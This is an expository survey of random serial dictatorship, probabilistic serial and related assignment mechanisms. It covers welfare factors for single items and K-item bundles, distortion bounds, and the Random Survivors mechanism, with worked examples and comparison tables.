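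The order matters much less for total welfare when preferences are varied. Pritchard and Wilson (2022), in *Asymptotic Welfare Performance of Boston Assignment Algorithms*, studied large problems in which each agent's ranking is drawn independently and uniformly at random. Once a fraction x of the agents have chosen, each item has been taken with probability x, so the next agent's k favorite items are all taken with probability about xᵏ. Averaged over all positions in the order, a fraction k/(k + 1) of agents get one of their top k items. Half get their first choice, and ten in eleven get one of their top ten. These averages are the same for every fixed order, but an agent 90% of the way through the order has only a 10% chance of getting her first choice. In this setting, randomizing the order makes the procedure fairer without changing the averages.

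### When utility falls linearly with rank

Under linear utilities, any serial dictatorship achieves at least half of the best possible total utility, even with a fixed order. When the agent in position t chooses, t − 1 items are already taken, so she gets her t-th choice or better, worth at least (n − t + 1)/n. These amounts add up to (n + 1)/2, and the best possible total is at most n.

RSD does better when some allocation gives nearly everyone an item close to the top of her ranking. With that allocation as the benchmark, the agent who arrives after a fraction x of the others is dead with probability at most about x, by the earlier proof. If she is dead, she still gets an item worth at least 1 − x, so she loses at most about x. Otherwise, she loses almost nothing. Her expected loss is therefore at most about x². The average of x² over the whole line is 1/3, so RSD achieves at least about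 2/3 of the best total when n is large.

Bhalgat and colleagues showed that this bound is tight. In their example, agents and items are numbered and divided into many equal blocks, and agent i could be given item i, one of her top choices. She ranks a small random sample of items from each earlier block above item i, and all the remaining items below it in numerical order. Low-numbered items are therefore in high demand, and by the time a fraction x of the agents have arrived, nearly all of the first xn items are gone. The item with the next agent's number is among these with probability about x. If it is, she must take an item she ranks around position xn or lower, and she loses about x or more. Her expected loss is again about x².

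For general rankings, the paper proves only that RSD achieves at least 52.6% of the best total. The proof has two cases. If the optimal allocation gives fewer than 77% of agents an item in the top 22% of their rankings, the best total is less than 0.95n, so the guaranteed n/2 is at least 52.6% of it. If at least 77% get such an item, applying the argument about dead agents to this group adds almost 0.028n to the guaranteed n/2.

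PS also achieves about 2/3 when nearly everyone can have a top choice, and at least 66.02% in general. The results for both measures, for large n, are as follows:

| Mechanism | Ordinal welfare factor | Linear welfare factor |
|---|---|---|
| Serial dictatorship, fixed order | 1/n | at least 1/2 |
| RSD | about 1/2 | between 0.526 and 2/3 |
| PS | 1/2 + 1/(2n) | between 0.6602 and 2/3 |

These ranges don't show that PS has a higher linear factor than RSD, and neither mechanism does better in every instance. In the four-agent example from the first section, PS has the higher total (3, compared with about 2.83 under RSD), but with X, Y and Z, RSD's is slightly higher (about 2.44, compared with about 2.42 under PS).

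Bhalgat and colleagues conjectured that the 52.6% guarantee could be improved, but no later work appears to have done so. Researchers have mostly turned to other measures. *Social welfare in one-sided matchings* (2014) puts RSD's worst-case share of the best total utility on the order of 1/√n when each agent's utilities range from 0 to 1 but need not be linear. Garg, Tao and Végh (2025), in *Tight Efficiency Bounds for the Probabilistic Serial and Related Mechanisms*, proved that no other lottery can give every agent more than ln n + 1 times their expected utility under PS, or about 5.6 times with 100 agents.

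The linear guarantee also depends on agents ranking every item. If they may leave unacceptable items off their lists, RSD's linear factor drops to about n^(−1/3), ignoring logarithmic terms. This assumes that an agent's utility falls in equal steps from 1 for the first item on her list to 1/ℓ for the last, where ℓ is the list's length.

An example with a million agents shows why. Ten thousand of them are specialists who each accept only one item, a different one for each specialist. The other 990,000 all want the same 100 common items, and each lists one specialist's item last, with 99 of them listing each such item. The common items run out almost immediately. A specialist then gets her item only if she picks before all 99 agents who also listed it, even though they value it at only 1/101. RSD achieves a total welfare of about 250, whereas giving the specialists their items would achieve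 10,000.

A fixed order can do even worse, with a factor of about (ln n)/n. Suppose there are 50 items and 100 agents. Each agent i among the first 50 accepts items 1 to i, preferring them in that order, and the other 50 agents each accept one item, different for each agent. If the agents choose in numerical order, each agent i among the first 50 gets the last item on her list, worth 1/i, and the other 50 get nothing. The total is about 4.5 out of a possible 50.

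### What the ordinal welfare factor leaves out

RSD's ordinal welfare factor remains about 1/2 when lists are incomplete. In the example with a million agents, RSD satisfies about 99% of them but achieves only 2.5% of the available utility. The benchmark that serves the specialists gives nothing to almost all the other agents, so any result satisfies them. Matching the benchmark for a large share of agents doesn't mean much when it leaves most of them with little.

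The ordinal factor also doesn't depend on how much each unsatisfied agent loses. In the chain example with 100 agents and a fixed order, only one agent is satisfied, but the other 99 all get their second choice, so the total linear utility is 99.01 out of a possible 99.99. The ordinal measure would be the same if those 99 agents had received their last choices.

A mechanism with a good ordinal factor may also give few agents their first choice. Chakrabarty and Swamy give an example, which we describe here with 10,000 agents. One hundred of them each have a different favorite item. The other 9,900 all rank the same additional item first. They are divided into 100 groups of 99, and each group ranks a different one of the first hundred agents' favorites second. Some allocation gives 101 agents their first choice, but RSD and PS each do so for only about two agents on average, because once the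 additional item is taken, each of the first hundred agents competes with a whole group for her favorite. Compared with any other allocation, both mechanisms still give about half of all agents or more an item they like at least as much, but those agents may include almost none of the 101.

Chakrabarty and Swamy therefore proposed a stricter standard, called rank approximation. For every r, it compares the number of agents who get one of their top r items with the maximum possible. They found a mechanism that always achieves at least half of this maximum, while RSD and PS can achieve only a fraction on the order of 1/√n. Their mechanism is not strategyproof, although a slightly randomized version has weaker protection against lying.

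Finally, the ordinal factor is an average over agents, so it can hide one agent who almost always loses. Suppose 100 students choose among 101 rooms. They all rank the same room first, but each has a different second choice. The benchmark gives Ann the best room and everyone else their second choice. Under RSD, the other 99 students are always satisfied, since each gets either the best room or her second choice. Ann gets the best room only when she is first in line, so she does worse than in the benchmark 99 times out of 100. RSD satisfies 99.01 students on average, whether Ann slightly prefers the best room or is the only student who can't manage the stairs to any other.

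## Serial dictatorship when each agent takes K items

When each agent takes one item, RSD satisfies close to half of the agents against any benchmark, and no mechanism can guarantee much more. When each agent takes her best available bundle of K items, the benchmark can be any division of the m = nK items into n bundles of K, and an agent is satisfied if she likes her bundle at least as much as her benchmark bundle. Bhalgat and colleagues proved that RSD's guarantee then falls to a fraction of agents on the order of 1/K. If 100 students take ten courses each, RSD may satisfy only five or six of them on average.

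### How one choice can spoil K bundles

Suppose two agents each take two of the items a, b, c and d. Both like {a,c} best. The benchmark gives each agent her second choice, which is {a,b} for agent 1 and {c,d} for agent 2. Whoever arrives first takes {a,c} and leaves {b,d} for the other, so in either order one agent does better than in the benchmark and the other does worse.

Bhalgat and colleagues built the same conflict for any K. A group of K agents shares K² items, which form K blocks of K items each. Every agent's first choice is the same bundle, made up of one item from each block, and agent j's second choice is block j. With K = 3, the items look like this:

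| | In everyone's first choice | Other items |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | a | b, c |
| Block 2 | d | e, f |
| Block 3 | g | h, i |

The first agent to pick takes {a,d,g}, which leaves no block complete. The other two agents each get a bundle they like less than their own block. If the benchmark gives each agent her block, RSD satisfies one agent in three, or one in K in general.

For larger numbers of agents, we can combine n/K such groups. Each agent ranks every bundle of her own group's items above all other bundles, and each group has exactly enough items for its members, so agents in different groups never compete for items. RSD then satisfies one agent per group, so its ordinal welfare factor is at most 1/K.

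Unlike in the one-item chain example, drawing the order at random doesn't help here, because every order satisfies exactly one agent per group.

The benchmark in this instance is Pareto efficient, since an agent can only do better by taking the shared first choice, which would break up everyone else's block. But no serial dictatorship produces it, because whoever goes first takes the shared bundle. When each agent takes only one item, every Pareto efficient allocation is the outcome of some order. Brandt, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Majoritarian Assignment Rules*, showed that in the one-item problem a Pareto efficient allocation also loses a majority vote to at most half of the other allocations. *Serial dictatorship and Pareto optimality* treats choosing in turn as a game and finds that, when some agents are entitled to several items, there are generally Pareto efficient allocations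 that are not an equilibrium of any such game.

### Why the loss is no worse than that

The proof that RSD always achieves a constant multiple of 1/K is short. Call a benchmark bundle spoiled once someone has taken any of its items. After t agents have chosen, they hold at most Kt items. Each item belongs to one benchmark bundle, so at most Kt bundles are spoiled. In the worst case, all of these belong to the n − t agents who are still waiting. The next arrival is equally likely to be any of those agents, so her bundle is intact with probability at least

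1 − Kt/(n − t) = (n − (K + 1)t)/(n − t).

If it is intact, she takes it or something she likes at least as much.

Suppose 100 agents take four items each. After ten arrivals, at most 40 bundles are spoiled, so at least 50 of the 90 waiting agents still have intact bundles, and the next arrival is satisfied with probability at least 5/9. After 20 arrivals, 80 bundles may be spoiled and 80 agents are waiting, so the argument guarantees nothing from then on.

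In general, the bound is positive until t reaches n/(K + 1). If we write x for t/n and let n grow, the guaranteed share of satisfied agents is

∫ (1 − Kx/(1 − x)) dx, from x = 0 to 1/(K + 1), which equals 1 − K ln(1 + 1/K).

For large K this is close to 1/(2K), and it is always slightly smaller. With four items each, it comes to 10.7%.

The proof assumes nothing about how agents rank bundles. It also covers agents who find some bundles unacceptable, because an agent who takes nothing doesn't make any bundle unavailable to others.

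### Narrowing the gap

In the worst case, RSD might satisfy between about 1/(2K) and 1/K of the agents, so these two results leave a gap of roughly a factor of two. No later paper appears to have closed it. A different, simpler instance, which is not in Bhalgat and colleagues' paper, removes most of the gap.

Suppose all n agents have the same lexicographic preferences over the nK items. The benchmark gives every agent exactly one of the n best items and K − 1 of the others. Under RSD, the first agent takes the K best items, the second takes the next K, and so on. The first n/K agents therefore take all of the n best items, and every remaining agent does worse than in the benchmark.

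Some of the first n/K agents do worse as well. The agent in position t is satisfied only if her best benchmark item is not among the (t − 1)K items already gone. Since the order is random, this has probability 1 − (t − 1)K/n. With 12 agents and four items each, the first three agents are satisfied with probabilities 1, 2/3 and 1/3, and the other nine never are. That makes two satisfied agents on average. In general the share is

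1/(2K) + 1/(2n).

For K = 1, this is the limit of 1/2 + 1/(2n) that applies to every mechanism in the one-item problem.

When preferences are responsive, RSD can't do worse than about 1/(2K) either. The general proof above gives a loose bound because it allows every spoiled bundle to belong to an agent who is still waiting, although some belong to agents who have already chosen. With K = 1 it guarantees only 1 − ln 2, or 31%, while the true value is about one half. The one-item proof avoided this by moving an agent to an earlier place in line and noting that every item the others had taken would still be taken.

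That fact survives with responsive preferences. Each agent takes her K best remaining items, so if someone joins the line ahead of her, she still takes whatever is left of her original bundle. We can therefore repeat the one-item proof with a single change: t + 1 agents can now spoil up to K(t + 1) benchmark bundles. After t arrivals, the next agent's bundle is spoiled with probability at most

(K(t + 1) + 1)/(n + 1),

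or about Kx after a fraction x of the agents have chosen. Her chance of being satisfied is therefore at least about 1 − Kx, which falls from 1 to 0 as x rises from 0 to 1/K. Adding this up over the line gives 1/(2K). Since lexicographic preferences are responsive, the instance with identical preferences shows that this is the exact value for large n.

With complements, the insertion step fails because adding an agent can free an item that was previously taken. Suppose K = 2, and Y likes {a,b} best and {c,d} second. If Y goes first, she takes a and b. If X joins the line ahead of her and takes {a,e}, Y takes {c,d} instead, which leaves b available. Connor and colleagues state this step only for agents who take one item each.

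The bounds for large n are as follows:

| K | Guarantee for any preferences, 1 − K ln(1 + 1/K) | Exact value for responsive preferences, 1/(2K) | Limit from the blocks, 1/K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.189 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.137 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 0.047 | 0.050 | 0.100 |

The true value for arbitrary preferences lies between the first two columns. It is unclear whether complements can push this value below 1/(2K), but when each agent takes ten items, the remaining uncertainty is only about three agents in a thousand.

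### How much value is lost

The ordinal welfare factor can be low even without complements, as the instance with identical lexicographic preferences shows. But complements affect how much the unsatisfied agents lose. The following calculations, which are also not in Bhalgat and colleagues' paper, assign values to the two instances.

In one version of the block example, only complete bundles have value. Each agent values her own block at 1, the shared first choice at very slightly more, and every other bundle at 0. RSD gives one agent in each group a value of about 1 and the others 0, so total value is about 1/K of the benchmark's. The ordinal factor describes the loss in total value well in this case.

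Now suppose that values are additive. Each agent values each item in the shared first choice at 1 + ε, where ε is tiny, the other K − 1 items in her own block at 1, and all remaining items at 0. She doesn't have to take items that are worthless to her. The first arrival takes the shared bundle, worth about K. Each of the others takes what is left of her own block, which is worth K − 1 instead of about K. They are all unsatisfied, so the ordinal factor is still 1/K, but each has lost only one useful item. The group's total value is about K + (K − 1)², compared with K² in the benchmark, a ratio of

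1 − 1/K + 1/K².

As K increases, the share of value that RSD preserves rises, from 75% for K = 2 to 91% for K = 10, while the ordinal factor gets worse.

The first agent gains almost nothing by choosing the shared bundle over her own block, but her choice reduces the other agents' total utility by about K − 1. Economists who simulated RSD with real students' course preferences call this behavior callous.

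In the instance where all agents have the same preferences, total value may not fall at all. Additive values can reproduce lexicographic preferences, and if all agents value the items identically, every allocation of all the items has the same total value. RSD satisfies only about 1/(2K) of the agents because it gives the best items to a few of them, which does not affect the total.

| Instance with K = 4 | Satisfied agents | Total value compared with the benchmark |
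|---|---|---|
| Blocks, only complete bundles useful | 1/4 | about 1/4 |
| Blocks, additive values | 1/4 | about 13/16 |
| Identical lexicographic preferences and values, many agents | about 1/8 | the same |

An ordinal factor of 1/K can therefore mean a serious loss of welfare, a minor one, or a very unequal division of the same total. Which one depends on how agents value incomplete bundles, information that RSD does not collect.

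### Whether another mechanism could do better

The drop to the order of 1/K comes from RSD, not from the problem itself. For every K, some lottery over allocations satisfies at least half the agents on average against any benchmark.

The reason is the same as for popular lotteries in the one-item problem. Suppose two players each name an allocation, and the first player's score is the number of agents who prefer her allocation minus the number who prefer the other player's. The rules treat both players alike, so neither has an advantage. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, some lottery over allocations therefore scores at least zero on average against every allocation the opponent could name. Compared with any benchmark, at least as many agents gain as lose on average, so on average no more than half are worse off.

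The argument does not use the number of items an agent receives. Voting theorists call such lotteries maximal lotteries, and *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) uses the minimax theorem to show that they exist for any voters' preferences over any finite set of alternatives. Here, the alternatives are the possible allocations of bundles.

In the block instance with K ≥ 2, the lottery can be the benchmark allocation, which gives each agent her own block. An agent can do better than her block only if she gets the shared first choice, and only one agent per group can get it. The benchmark therefore satisfies at least K − 1 of the K agents against any other allocation, whereas RSD may satisfy only one.

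One half is also the most that any mechanism can guarantee with bundles. Suppose all agents rank the same n disjoint bundles at the top, in the same order. If the benchmark assigns these bundles at random, the calculation for single items still applies, and no allocation satisfies more than (n + 1)/2 agents on average.

Finding a maximal lottery is much harder than running RSD. A linear program can compute one from a list of all the alternatives, but there are about 11.7 billion ways to divide 20 items among four agents with five each. Brandt and colleagues note that when each agent receives one item, an efficient algorithm can find a maximal lottery without listing every allocation. The mechanism would also need every agent's ranking of bundles, and the minimax argument gives agents no reason to report their rankings honestly.

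A guarantee on the order of 1/K also appears in a related problem in which nobody has preferences. Requests for sets of k items arrive one at a time, in the worst possible order, and a planner must accept or reject each one immediately. She tries to accept as many as possible without promising any item twice. If she accepts every request she can, she may accept only 1/k of the best possible number, because one accepted request can block k others. Tröbst and Udwani (2024), in *Almost Tight Bounds for Online Hypergraph Matching*, proved that no rule, even a randomized one, can guarantee more than about 2/k when k is large. If the planner may accept fractions of requests, the guarantee rises to about 1/ln k. For k = 100, that is roughly 22% instead of at most about 2%.

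This comparison is limited because agents in house allocation always take something and arrive in random order. But it suggests that dividing bundles into shares might reduce the damage. PS allocates items in shares, although Bhalgat and colleagues left open how it performs under their measure when agents want several items.

### Welfare by the rank of the bundle

Bhalgat and colleagues did not extend their linear measure to bundles. The simplest extension gives an agent's favorite K-item bundle a value of 1 and lowers the value in equal steps down her whole ranking of bundles. Under this measure, a serial dictatorship achieves at least 1/(K + 1) of the best possible total value, even with a fixed order.

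When the agent in position t chooses, the agents ahead of her have taken (t − 1)K items. She can choose any bundle of K items from the remaining m − (t − 1)K. In the worst case, the available bundles are the lowest in her ranking, and she takes the best of them. Her value is therefore at least the share of all bundles that are still available.

Suppose there are 20 items and ten agents who take two each. When the sixth agent chooses, half of the items remain, but they form only 45 of the original 190 pairs. She is therefore guaranteed only her 146th choice or better, worth at least 45/190, or 24%.

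With m = nK and many agents, about (1 − x)ᴷ of the bundles are still available after a fraction x of the agents have chosen. Averaged over all agents, this share is 1/(K + 1), compared with 1/2 for single items. The average is slightly higher for any finite number of agents. In the example with 20 items, it is 37.6%, compared with a limit of one third.

*Allocating Indivisible Items in Categorized Domains* (Mackin and Xia, 2015) studies the corresponding problem when items come in categories and each agent receives one from each. In its example, ten students in a seminar each need one of ten topics and one of ten dates, so there are 100 possible bundles. A student who chooses when j topics and j dates remain can pick any of j² bundles. In the order they choose, the ten students are therefore guaranteed their 1st, 20th, 37th, 52nd, 65th, 76th, 85th, 92nd, 97th and 100th choices or better.

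Mackin and Xia proved that a single problem can meet all of these bounds exactly. In that problem, another allocation would give at least nine of the ten students their first choice and the remaining student her first or second. The serial dictatorship achieves an average value of 38.5%, even though nearly 100% is possible. With p categories and many agents, the ratio approaches 1/(p + 1), so this guarantee can't be improved for a fixed order.

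A random order improves the guarantee somewhat when nearly everyone could have a bundle close to the top of her ranking. With K = 2, an agent who arrives after a fraction x of the others finds an item in her benchmark bundle already taken with probability at most 2x/(1 − x), and even then she gets a value of at least about (1 − x)². Averaging over all positions in the order gives a guarantee of at least about 0.37, compared with 0.33 for a fixed order. The gain is smaller than in the one-item problem, where the same argument raised the guarantee from 1/2 to 2/3.

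These low figures depend partly on measuring value by the rank of the bundle. If values are additive and each agent values the 20 items at 20, 19, 18 and so on down to 1, the sixth agent does worst when her ten favorite items are gone. She then takes her 11th and 12th choices, which are worth 19 together, or 49% of the 39 her best pair is worth, rather than 24%. With these values, any serial dictatorship achieves at least half of the best possible total for every K, because at worst the agents together receive each value from 20 down to 1 once. The two measures differ because 145 of the 190 pairs contain at least one of an agent's top ten items. If she ranks all of those pairs above the others, her best remaining pair is only her 146th choice, even if she would lose little by taking it.

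Mackin and Xia compared serial dictatorships with procedures in which agents choose an item from one category at a time, in any sequence. If agents always aim for their best available bundle, serial dictatorships have the best worst-case total rank, but the last student in the seminar may get her 100th choice out of 100. In their simulations with two categories and up to 11 agents, serial dictatorship also did better on total rank, but a procedure that reversed the order for the second category did better for the worst-off agent.

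We can also help late agents by letting agents take different numbers of items, while each still takes all of hers in one turn. Bouveret, Gilbert and colleagues give an example with two agents and five items in *Constrained Serial Dictatorships can be Fair*. Each agent values her favorite item at 50 and the others at 10, 4, 2 and 1, and all rankings are equally likely. If the first agent takes two items and the second takes three, their expected values are 60 and 40.2. If the first takes one and the second takes four, their expected values are 50 and 53.6, which raises both the total and the worse-off agent's value. Each agent still chooses only once, so neither can gain by choosing dishonestly. However, the best quotas depend on the values. If the first two items in each ranking were almost equally valuable and the rest nearly worthless, the first agent would lose about half her value by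 giving up her second pick.

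## Guarantees measured in value rather than rank

When each agent takes ten items, RSD may satisfy only 5% to 10% of agents against some benchmarks, but the loss of total value can range from zero to severe. Distortion measures this loss directly, as the best possible total value divided by the mechanism's expected total value, in the worst case over all values that fit the agents' rankings. A distortion of 1 means that no value is lost, while a distortion of 4 means that the mechanism's expected total may be only a quarter of what a planner who knew the values could achieve.

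Distortion depends on how much each agent loses, which the ordinal welfare factor ignores. It also doesn't fix in advance how value falls with rank, whereas the linear welfare factor does. But the values need some limit, as the example of the student who valued one room at a million showed. Usually, each agent's values for all the items must add up to 1. An agent who cares about only one item then values it at 1, and one who likes 100 items equally values each at 0.01.

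### Worst cases with one item each

Without a lottery, the best possible distortion is on the order of n². Any mechanism that gives one agent her favorite item has distortion at most n², because it achieves a total value of at least 1/n and no allocation's total value can exceed n.

Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2020), in *A Few Queries Go a Long Way*, give an example that shows why no deterministic mechanism does much better. Suppose 100 agents all rank item a first. They form 50 pairs, and each pair has its own second choice, which both of its members share. Once the mechanism has chosen an allocation, the values could turn out as follows:

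- The agent who gets a values all 100 items equally, at 0.01 each.
- An agent who gets her second choice values only a.
- Everyone else values a and her second choice at 1/2 each, and nothing else.

The total is 0.01. In at least 49 of the pairs, someone does not get her second choice, which she values at 1/2, so another allocation would achieve a total of at least 24.5, or 2,450 times as much.

A lottery lowers the best possible distortion to the order of √n, and RSD achieves it. In an example adapted from *Social welfare in one-sided matchings*, there are 100 agents in ten groups of ten, and ten popular items. Agents in the same group have the same ranking, which starts with a popular item that no other group ranks first, followed by the other nine popular items. In each group, one agent values only her first choice, at 1, and the other nine value each popular item at 1/10. Giving the ten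 agents who value only one item their first choices achieves a total value of 10.

The rankings don't show which agents are single-minded. Under any lottery, someone in each group has at most a 1/10 chance of getting the group's first choice, and that agent may be the single-minded one. If this is true in every group, the ten single-minded agents contribute at most 1 in total. The popular items are worth only 1/10 each to anyone else, so they add at most 1 more. The distortion is therefore at least 5, and at least √n/2 in general.

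RSD never does much worse than this. An agent has a j/n chance of being among the first j to choose, in which case she gets one of her top j items, so her expected value is at least the average of her values, 1/n. The expected total is therefore at least 1, which is enough if the best total is no more than about √n. If instead a group of k agents, with k larger than √n, could each get an item worth nearly 1, each choice removes at most two of them from those still waiting with their item available: the agent choosing and the agent whose item she takes. The first k/2 agents to choose are therefore expected to include a share of the group on the order of k/n, which is at least 1/√n, whose items are still available.

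Asking agents for their values doesn't improve the order of this bound if they must have no reason to lie. *Social welfare in one-sided matchings* proves the same √n limit for every strategyproof lottery, even those that ask for values. Values can still help a little. With three agents whose values range from 0 to 1, RSD has a distortion of 1.5, the lowest of any mechanism that uses only rankings, while a strategyproof mechanism that also uses values achieves 1.43.

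Worst-case results are also discouraging when preferences reflect distance, as when students prefer nearby schools. Charikar, Haqi and colleagues (2026), in *Sublinear Metric Distortion for Matching*, proved that the expected total distance under RSD can be almost n times the minimum, and that the ratio of PS's total distance to the minimum can grow exponentially with n. They also found the first mechanism whose worst-case ratio grows more slowly than n, at a rate of about n^0.79.

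### Worst cases with several items each

The closest worst-case result for quotas is in *Don't Roll the Dice, Ask Twice* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2022), which shows that a mechanism can achieve a distortion on the order of √n by asking each agent for the values of only two items. The mechanism uses no lottery, and the result requires no limit on the values.

With 100 agents who each get one item, the mechanism first asks each agent how much she values her favorite item. It then runs a trial serial dictatorship with ten copies of every item and asks each agent how much she values the item she gets in the trial. Finally, it chooses the allocation with the highest total value, counting only the values agents reported.

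The bound comes from comparing the result with the best allocation. Some agents do no better in the best allocation than in the trial. At most ten agents got the same item in the trial, and the mechanism could give that item to whichever of them values it most, so it loses at most a factor of ten on this group. Other agents get something in the best allocation that they like better than their trial item. All ten copies of that better item must have run out, which can happen to at most ten items, so there are at most ten such agents. The mechanism could pick the one with the highest value for her favorite item and give her that item, so it loses at most a factor of ten on this group too. Including the agents whose values are already known, the distortion is at most 21.

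The same approach works when each agent may take up to K items and values are additive. For any fixed K, two questions per agent still give a distortion on the order of √n, although the constant in the proof grows at least as fast as K². With λ questions per agent, no deterministic mechanism can achieve a distortion below the order of n^(1/λ).

If the mechanism uses only rankings and each agent takes exactly K items, two short calculations, which are not in these papers, show that the best possible distortion of a lottery is between √n/2 and n. The upper bound comes from allocating the items at random, which gives each agent an expected value of 1/n, for a total of 1. The lower bound comes from replacing each item in the ten-group example with K identical items, each worth 1/K as much. In each group, at least one agent still receives, in expectation, at most a tenth of the items that the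 group ranks highest.

The true value can be close to n when K is very large. Halpern and Shah (2021), in *Fair and Efficient Resource Allocation with Partial Information*, proved that the best possible distortion is exactly n when there are no quotas. In their argument for two agents, both rank 20,000 items in the same order, but one values only the top 100, at 1/100 each, while the other values only the top 10,000, at 1/10,000 each. Giving the first agent the top 100 and the second the next 9,900 achieves a total value of 1.99. Because the rankings are identical, the mechanism can't tell which agent is which, and the total value of any lottery, averaged over the two possible cases, is at most 1. The same holds with quotas of 10,000 items each. With more agents, each additional one values a far longer list than the one before, so K must grow exponentially with n. The result therefore has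 little bearing on students who take ten courses each.

### When favorites are random

These bounds assume the worst possible values for the mechanism. Caragiannis and colleagues instead assume that tastes are random. Agent i has a quota of b_i items, the quotas add up to m, and each set of b_i items is equally likely to be her favorite bundle, independently of the other agents. One agent may value everything a thousand times as much as another, and an agent's values for different items may be correlated. The mechanism is not given these distributions. Distortion is now the expected best total divided by the mechanism's expected total, in the worst case over all such distributions.

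Even here, no mechanism that uses only rankings can guarantee a distortion below e/(e − 1), or about 1.582. Suppose each of 100 agents gets one item, and values any given item at 1 with probability 1/10,000 and at 0 otherwise. On average, about one agent values any item, and such an agent almost always values only one. A planner who knew the values would give that agent the item.

She can't be identified from the rankings, so the best the mechanism can do is give as many agents as possible their first choice. But each item has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of being nobody's first choice, so on average at most about 63% of agents can get theirs. As n grows, this bound approaches 1 − 1/e. It holds even if the mechanism can use the probability of each value.

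Pritchard and Wilson found the same constant in the Boston mechanism, in which everyone first bids for her favorite item and each item goes to one of its bidders. About 63% of agents get their favorite in this first round. Serial dictatorship gives only half of agents their first choice, because an agent whose favorite is gone may take someone else's.

With quotas, the corresponding limit depends on the probability that an item belongs to at least one agent's favorite bundle, which is

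1 − (1 − b₁/m)(1 − b₂/m) … (1 − bₙ/m).

If all quotas equal K, each factor is 1 − 1/n, which doesn't depend on K. With ten agents, an average of 65% of items are in someone's favorite bundle, whether each agent takes one item or ten.

### The Random Survivors mechanism

Caragiannis and colleagues' Random Survivors mechanism achieves a distortion of 1.582 for all quotas. Each agent names her b_i favorite items, in no particular order. The mechanism then proceeds in two steps:

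1. Each agent independently becomes a "survivor" with probability 1 − (b_i − 1)/(3m).
2. Each item goes to a randomly chosen survivor among those who named it.

The planner can distribute any leftover items however she likes, since the guarantee doesn't count them.

The first step protects agents with small quotas. Suppose there are 100 items, Ann's quota is 1 and Bob's is 99. Bob names Ann's favorite item 99% of the time. Without the first step, a coin toss would then decide who gets it, so Ann would get her favorite only 50.5% of the time. Bob would get each of his favorites 99.5% of the time, because Ann rarely wants the same one. With the first step, Bob survives with probability 1 − 98/300, or about 67%:

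| | Without the first step | With the first step |
|---|---|---|
| Ann gets her favorite | 50.5% | 66.7% |
| Bob gets any given favorite | 99.5% | 67.0% |

Ann would also face about one rival on average if her competitors were 99 people who each wanted one item. But the number of rivals would vary, and 37% of the time there would be none, which brings her chance to about 63%. Bob is a rival almost every time, so her chance against him is only slightly above 50%. Caragiannis and colleagues chose the survival probability so that an agent with a quota of b reduces the others' chances by no more than b separate agents with quotas of 1 would.

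Agents with large quotas can withstand this because they face less competition, as the other quotas add up to only m − b_i, and they always survive with probability above 2/3. Every agent therefore gets each of her favorite items with probability at least 1 − 1/e. When many agents have equal quotas, the first step has little effect. For example, with 100 agents who take ten items each, everyone survives with probability 99.7%.

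The distortion bound follows because, with additive values, each agent expects at least 63% of the value of her favorite bundle, and no allocation could give her more than its full value. The bound holds however large her values are. Agents also have no reason to lie if they know only that the others' favorites are random and that the others report truthfully, because all items are then equally contested.

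The guarantee extends to submodular values, under which the value of an additional item never increases as an agent gets more items. Two overlapping courses might be worth 7 each but only 10 together, so half of the bundle has more than half of its value. The argument fails for complements, because half of the bundle may then be worth nothing.

### Deciding for one agent at a time

Sometimes the planner must approach agents in a fixed order and assign each one's items before hearing from the next. Such one-pass mechanisms cannot guarantee a distortion below 2 − 1/n.

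Suppose each of n agents gets one item, and the first n − 1 agents get their favorites with probability β on average. By the time the last agent chooses, at least β(n − 1) items are gone on average, so her favorite is still there with probability at most 1 − β(n − 1)/n. Raising β lowers this bound, so the highest probability that can be guaranteed to each agent is n/(2n − 1), slightly more than one half. If only the agent with the worst chance values anything, the mechanism loses almost half of the best possible total value.

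A one-pass mechanism can match this limit by sometimes refusing the early agents. With four agents and quotas of 5, the first agent is allowed to take whatever remains of its favorite bundle with probability 4/7, the second with probability 2/3, the third with probability 4/5, and the fourth with probability 1. Each agent then gets any given favorite with probability 4/7, so the distortion is 1.75.

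The agent with the largest quota should go last. Only the other agents' choices can hurt the last agent, and the others take the fewest items when her quota is the largest. The mechanism can give Ann and Bob each of their favorite items with probability 99% if Ann goes first, but it can guarantee only about 50% if Bob does. In general, it guarantees a distortion of 2 − b/m, where b is the largest quota.

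This limit applies only to fixed orders. If agents arrive in random order, the planner can run Random Survivors by letting each survivor take whatever remains of her favorite bundle, and the distortion is still at most 1.582.

### Very unequal quotas

The case of Ann and Bob also shows that a distortion of 1.582 can be a weak result. A planner could give Ann her favorite and Bob everything else, with almost no loss, but Random Survivors gives Bob each favorite only about two thirds of the time. Caragiannis and colleagues therefore define the distortion gap, which compares a mechanism's distortion with the best possible for the same quotas. The gap for Random Survivors is at least 1.5.

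They reduce the gap to 1.076 with a more complicated mechanism. It sets aside the agent with the largest quota, runs Random Survivors for the others, and then cancels some of their assignments with carefully chosen probabilities. The agent with the largest quota then takes all of her favorites that are free and, with a certain probability, those that others still hold. The proven bound is weakest when one agent's quota is half of all the items. The mechanism then has a distortion of at most 1.435, while no mechanism can guarantee less than 1.333 if a second agent's quota is the other half.

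### Why the guarantee doesn't fall with K

RSD's ordinal welfare factor is on the order of 1/K, while Random Survivors preserves 63% of the value for every K. One reason for the difference is the assumption about tastes. In the block example, all K agents in a group have the same favorite bundle. If three agents chose their favorite bundles of three from nine items at random, the probability that all three chose the same bundle would be 1 in 7,056.

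The choice of welfare measure matters at least as much. Suppose many agents take K items each under RSD and all rankings are equally likely. On average, agents get half of their K favorite items, whatever K is. But the share who get all K favorites is again 1/(K + 1), so when each agent takes ten items, only one in 11 gets all ten favorites.

A similar calculation for Random Survivors shows why it matters that there are no complements:

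| Mechanism, K = 10 | Favorite items received | Agents who get all ten |
|---|---|---|
| RSD | 50% | 9% |
| Random Survivors, separate draw for each item | 63% | 1% |
| Random Survivors, agents in random order | 63% | 10% |

With additive values, the two versions of Random Survivors are equally good, and both beat RSD. If only the complete bundle has value, the version with separate draws is by far the worst of the three, because an agent must win ten draws. Using one order for all the items concentrates the losses on fewer agents.

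### When tastes are correlated

In practice, many students want the same courses. Suppose everyone's favorites are drawn at random from the same popular fifth of the items. An agent who wants a popular item then has about five rivals for it on average, and Random Survivors gives agents each of their favorites with probability about 20%. Its distortion can be as high as 5, and no mechanism that uses only rankings can guarantee less, because at most a fifth of the items are anyone's favorites.

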